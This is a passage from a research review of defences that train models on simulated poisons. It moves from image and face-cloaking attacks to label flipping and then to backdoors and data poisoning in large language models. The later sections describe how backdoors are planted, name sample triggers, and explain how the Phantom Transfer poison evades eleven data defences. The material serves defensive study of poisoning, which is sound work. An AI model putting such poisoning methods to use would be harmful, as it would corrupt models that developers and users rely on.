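The paper describes the method as more than 50 times faster than earlier generative cleaners, which process each image hundreds of times. That figure doesn't show whether it is faster than simulated-poison training. The main version has 300 million parameters, about 27 times as many as the ResNet-18 it protects, and the defender first has to train it for 100 passes. The paper gives no total time. Its recommended procedure also cleans test images, so the defence still needs extra computation after training.

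The paper also reports that the rebuilt images are nearly identical to the originals, but the code it describes seems too small to hold that much detail. Choosing one of 512 vectors for each of 64 positions takes 576 bits, or 72 bytes, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. The published description of the method may therefore be incomplete.

Plain JPEG compression, which the paper includes as a baseline, also stopped both attacks completely, with accuracy of 90.0% against gradient matching and 90.4% against Bullseye Polytope. Compressing 50,000 small images takes very little time and requires no training. An attacker who expected compression could try to simulate it while crafting the poisons, just as gradient matching simulates flips and crops.

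### Missing from newer comparisons

Researchers have largely stopped comparing new defences with simulated-poison training. The 2022 papers on EPIC and FrieNDs tested it. Hong and colleagues discussed it in 2024, but the "AT" row in their comparison table is ordinary adversarial training. The later papers on PUREVQ-GAN, RandEigen and SAGE leave it out altogether. Its long training time is a plausible reason, especially now that many experiments use 200 passes.

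The available comparisons also favour the methods that need less computation, because Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues do not describe adapting their gradient-matching poisons to any of the defences in their tables, as Geiping and colleagues did for their own defence. Liu and colleagues did adapt the Sleeper Agent backdoor attack to FrieNDs, and its success rate rose from 21.5% to about 31%, a difference within the margin of error. They did not report the same test for gradient matching, so it is unclear whether FrieNDs would match simulated-poison training against a targeted attacker who had prepared for the defence.

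## Has the idea been tried on faces, labels and text?

Researchers have trained models on simulated poisons to counter photo-cloaking tools, wrong labels and backdoors in language models. They all modified the procedure of Geiping and colleagues, changing how the defender makes the poisons, what the model learns from them, or both.

### Photos altered to defeat face recognition

Some people poison data to protect themselves. Fawkes and LowKey are free tools that people can use to slightly alter their photos before posting them online. If a company uses these photos to build a face-recognition system, the system should fail to recognise the person in an unaltered picture, such as one from a security camera. This is a clean-label attack because the altered photos still carry the right name and the later picture doesn't need to be changed.

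Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, took the company's role to test how long this protection lasts, so the "defender" in their experiments is the party invading people's privacy.

Anyone can run the tools, so the company can make its own altered photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They altered the pictures of 265 celebrities with Fawkes 0.3, and the pictures of smaller groups within those 265 with Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey. Then they fine-tuned an existing face network on the original and altered pictures together, all labeled with the correct names.

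In each of 20 trials, a different celebrity from outside that group altered all their training photos. The system identified the person in a new picture by finding the most similar training photo. Without the defence, it got 55% to 77% of these celebrities' pictures wrong, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people who had not altered their photos. With the defence, it made no more mistakes on these celebrities than on the average person. The same network also resisted all three tools on a second collection of celebrity photos. Some of this resistance may have come from the starting network, which the makers of Fawkes had already adversarially trained on other faces.

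The company has an easier job than a defender who crafts new poisons for each batch. It can alter the photos once and reuse them, because the tools don't adapt to its network and nobody can change a photo after the company has collected it. An ordinary poisoner's images are also fixed once a victim has downloaded them, so the company's real advantage is having the attacker's own tool. A defender against targeted poisoning has to guess how the attacker makes the poisons.

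It is unclear whether the defence would work against a tool the company doesn't have, because all three tools contributed to the fine-tuning data. The only test across tools used a separate network that detects altered photos. A detector trained on Fawkes had 99.4% accuracy on LowKey, but one trained on LowKey found only 44% of the photos altered with Fawkes. Resisting an alteration is a different task from detecting it, but the result is a reason not to assume that the defence carries over from one tool to another. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool using secret randomness for each user might defeat this kind of training, though designing one is an open problem.

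The tools were also weak attacks. Fawkes 1.0 failed against two newer face networks that had never trained on altered photos, and LowKey failed against one of them. A company could therefore have defeated either tool by switching networks.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran a highly accurate network first and used the resistant one only when the first had low confidence. The pair resisted Fawkes and LowKey and was at least as accurate as the first network alone. This works because the two tools don't steer the system towards a particular wrong name. It would be less useful against targeted poisons, which can make a network assign the attacker's label with high confidence.

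### Flipped labels

An attacker who controls the labelling can change the labels and leave the images or texts alone. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, by Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, presents FLORAL, a defence against such attacks. The attacker wants to lower the model's overall accuracy, an aim that Geiping and colleagues excluded from their threat model.

FLORAL trains a support vector machine (SVM), which classifies a new example by a weighted vote of the training examples:

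$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j\lambda_j\,y_j\,K(x,x_j)+b\Big)$$

Each label y_j is +1 or −1, K measures how similar two examples are, b is a constant, and λ_j is the weight of example j. The examples with large weights determine where the decision boundary lies, so they are the ones worth mislabelling. The simulated attacker flips the k labels that carry the most weight, and the model chooses its weights given those flips:

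$$\min_{\lambda}\;\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\tilde y_i\tilde y_j\,K(x_i,x_j)-\sum_i\lambda_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\tilde y_i\lambda_i=0,\;\;0\le\lambda_i\le C$$

$$\text{where}\quad\tilde y\in\arg\max_{y'}\sum_{i:\,y'_i\neq y_i}\lambda_i\quad\text{with exactly }k\text{ flips}$$

C limits the influence of any one example. In each round, the defender ranks the examples by weight, takes the top B, and flips the labels of k of them, chosen at random (B was 2k in the experiments). The defender takes one gradient step on the weights using the flipped labels, then adjusts the weights to satisfy the constraints again. Bal and colleagues prove that this process settles at an equilibrium if it starts close to one and the steps are small enough. The proof does not guarantee any level of accuracy under attack.

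FLORAL breaks the main rule of simulated-poison training by training the model on wrong labels. This can still help because the flips change every round, so the model learns not to depend heavily on any one label. Also, when there are only two classes, flipping a label that a real attacker has already flipped corrects it. Bal and colleagues found that FLORAL corrected 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels this way on a synthetic dataset called Moon.

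The table shows accuracy at the end of training on Moon, a dataset of 2,000 two-dimensional points, and on 50,000 film reviews from IMDB. For the reviews, the neural network is RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and both SVMs use features from RoBERTa.

| Data | Labels flipped by the attacker | Neural network | Plain SVM | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
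| Moon | None | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Moon | 15% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| Moon | 25% | 64.7% | 71.7% | 76.8% |
| Film reviews | None | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Film reviews | 25% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| Film reviews | 40% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

FLORAL clearly helps on the Moon dataset. On the film reviews, it beats RoBERTa by nine points when the attacker flips 40% of the labels. A plain SVM trained without simulated attacks beats RoBERTa by almost as much, so simulating the flips adds about half a point.

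Ordinary adversarial training kept a neural network at 85.3% accuracy on the Moon dataset with 20% of the labels flipped, close to FLORAL's 86.5%. With 25% flipped, the network's accuracy fell to 65.5%, hardly better than without adversarial training.

Bal and colleagues report that a neural network combined with FLORAL classified MNIST's images of handwritten digits more accurately under attack than one without it. They also report better accuracy on Moon and MNIST against three previously published label-flipping attacks that FLORAL does not simulate.

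### Why words need a different kind of attack

No published study appears to have trained a large language model on poisons crafted afresh in every batch. The main obstacle is the attack step, which shifts each input slightly in the direction of a gradient and clips the change to ±ε. This works for images, where a colour value can be raised from 120 to 123. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, so a defender can't change them by small amounts. Even one changed word is visible and may alter the meaning enough to make the original label wrong.

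Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, get around this by having a language model write the triggers. They first train a small text classifier, BERT-base, on the poisoned data, and use the examples on which its confidence varies most early in training to guess the attacker's target label. Llama-3.3-70B then rewrites texts that have other labels, using feedback from the classifier to revise its own instructions until the classifier gives the rewritten texts the target label. In one example, it rediscovered the real trigger, "cf". The defender then retrains the classifier on the original and rewritten texts, keeping the original labels.

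Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the method cut the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.3%. The method resembles simulated-poison training, but the defender optimises the alterations only once, against a model that already contains the backdoor, and looks for that particular backdoor. The attacker poisoned 20% of the data, which makes the pattern easier to find than it would be at a realistic poisoning rate.

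Instead of changing the words, a defender can also perturb the model's internal activations, which are numbers computed from the words and can change by small amounts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a test on five language models that complied with harmful requests whenever a keyword unknown to the defender appeared. Training the models to prefer harmless answers while an adversary perturbed their activations was very successful at removing all five backdoors, with no substantial evidence of harm to ordinary performance. Earlier research had found that adversarial training often failed to remove a backdoor.

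It is not clear where in the network to apply the perturbation. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) reports attempts to remove eight keyword backdoors from Llama-2-7b-chat. For the same backdoors, perturbing the model's internal activations worked better with one fine-tuning dataset, and perturbing the numbers that represent the input tokens worked better with another.

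*BEEAR* (2024) applies a similar search to the internal representation of the last few tokens. It argues that attackers would find it hard to adapt to this defence because they would have to solve a multi-level optimisation problem. That difficulty is weak evidence of safety, since defences against test-time attacks have been broken after seeming hard to attack.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, imitate the trigger itself. They put a string of adjustable numbers p in front of each text x and tune it until the model gives the attacker's response r. Then they fix p and train the model's weights θ to give the clean answer y instead:

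$$p^*=\arg\max_{p}\sum\log\Pr\nolimits_{\theta}(r\mid p,x),\qquad\theta^*=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum\log\Pr\nolimits_{\theta}(y\mid p^*,x)$$

Their experiments used the trigger "Current year 2023" and the response "You are stupid", and they report that the method removed the backdoor with little harm to the model's abilities. However, the defender has to know at least part of the response, so someone must already have noticed the model misbehaving.

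All these perturbations change how a model handles the same input, so the methods are closer to ordinary adversarial training than to simulated-poison training.

### Triggers planted by the defender

A defender can skip the search and insert made-up triggers, much as Geiping and colleagues pasted random patches onto images. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) does this while teaching language models to follow instructions. Kim and Lee chose four two-letter triggers, such as "mn", paired each with a meaningless string of words, and inserted each pair into 1% of the training data. The attacker had poisoned another 20%. They expected the model to learn one shared mechanism for all the triggers. They then fine-tuned it on 128 clean examples to answer normally when the defender's triggers appeared, which should disable the attacker's trigger too.

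The attacks made the models abusive or made them refuse to answer. They succeeded 36% to 96% of the time on undefended Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, and at most 3.7% of the time after the defence. Qwen3-8B followed 77% to 89% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data. Before the second stage, the defender's triggers sometimes set off the attacker's behaviour and vice versa, which supports the idea of a shared mechanism.

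The result depends heavily on the number of triggers. These are attack success rates for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Defender's triggers | Attacker's trigger: rare word | Attacker's trigger: sentence structure | Attacker's trigger: fixed sentence | Attacker's trigger: writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
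| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

Kim and Lee suggest that with six triggers, the model learns to respond oddly to anything odd in the input. A real defender could not easily discover this failure, because measuring it requires the attacker's trigger. Simulated-poison training might avoid the problem, since it never rewards the model for reacting to a trigger, but nobody has tested that on text.

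For images, the noise patches and the logo raised the question of whether learning to ignore one trigger helps against others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in six language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models contained up to eight backdoors, such as switching to French or German, writing in capitals, or printing "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the other triggers.

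In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that control capital letters also suppressed the French backdoor, while training on clean text alone did not. The two backdoors that print a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. Removing one backdoor suppressed another more strongly when the two removals changed the model's internal activations in similar ways.

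Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's as well. Their results give this some support, but their own triggers were all strings of three unusual words, so the tests don't show whether protection would extend to a different kind of trigger, such as a writing style.

Removal took only about 200 texts containing the trigger. Each run consisted of 20 updates on batches of 1,024 texts, 1% of which contained it. If similar numbers are enough in larger models, a defender might not need simulated poisons in every batch, which would save much of the computing time that the image version requires.

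Other methods use planted text without teaching the model to ignore it. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a harmless trigger to 20% to 30% of the training examples and pairs it with new, safe labels. Once the model is in use, the method adds the same trigger to every input to override the attacker's trigger. On one film-review task with Qwen-3, this cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 0.3% and another's from 100% to 13.8%. The attacker's backdoor may still be in the model, and the protection depends on adding the harmless trigger every time.

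In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out when the model is in use. This worked better against backdoors when the instruction more accurately described the model as having a backdoor. A developer who suspects nothing specific would find such an instruction hard to write.

### Attacks on larger models

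Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that large training sets don't protect a model by diluting the poisons. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a trigger that makes a model produce gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning experiments, too, the number of poisons mattered much more than their share of the data.

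For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, so a filter would have to find them among the equivalent of roughly 155 million documents of the same length. Simulated-poison training doesn't have to find the poisons, which makes it more attractive here than on a small image dataset. But the result doesn't show how many simulated poisons a larger model would need. Further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but only slowly.

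In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) developed a poison that contains no visible trigger and no wrong answers. They told one language model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and had it answer everyday requests briefly. Then they deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. Models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, even when they and the first model came from different companies.

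The attack survived ten defences that filter or rewrite the training data, as well as a control that deletes 10% of the examples at random. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion in 64% of tests after the control, 66% after a filter designed with exact knowledge of how the attack worked, and 44% after another model had paraphrased every answer. Spectral signatures and Activation Clustering, which had stopped Bullseye Polytope in the transfer setting, also failed. The most successful defence, a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, eliminated one of four preferences in GPT-4.1 Mini but left the others at 34% to 56%.

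The attacker needs far more control over the data than in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. In the main tests, all the training examples were poisoned, and success depended on the percentage of poisons rather than their number. For example, 2,000 poisons in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. The results probably differ because clean text rarely contains a secret trigger and so doesn't teach the model to ignore it, whereas ordinary answers can counteract a general preference.

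None of the 11 defences simulates poisons during training, so Phantom Transfer is not evidence against the idea. The attack resembles the clean-label image attacks more than most language-model backdoors do, because each poisoned answer is acceptable on its own and the question that reveals the preference is unaltered. Keeping the correct answers would not be enough to stop it, since the poisoned answers already count as correct. A defender could simulate the attack by having models with randomly chosen preferences write part of each batch, and by using questions about favourites, paired with neutral answers, as the surrogate targets.
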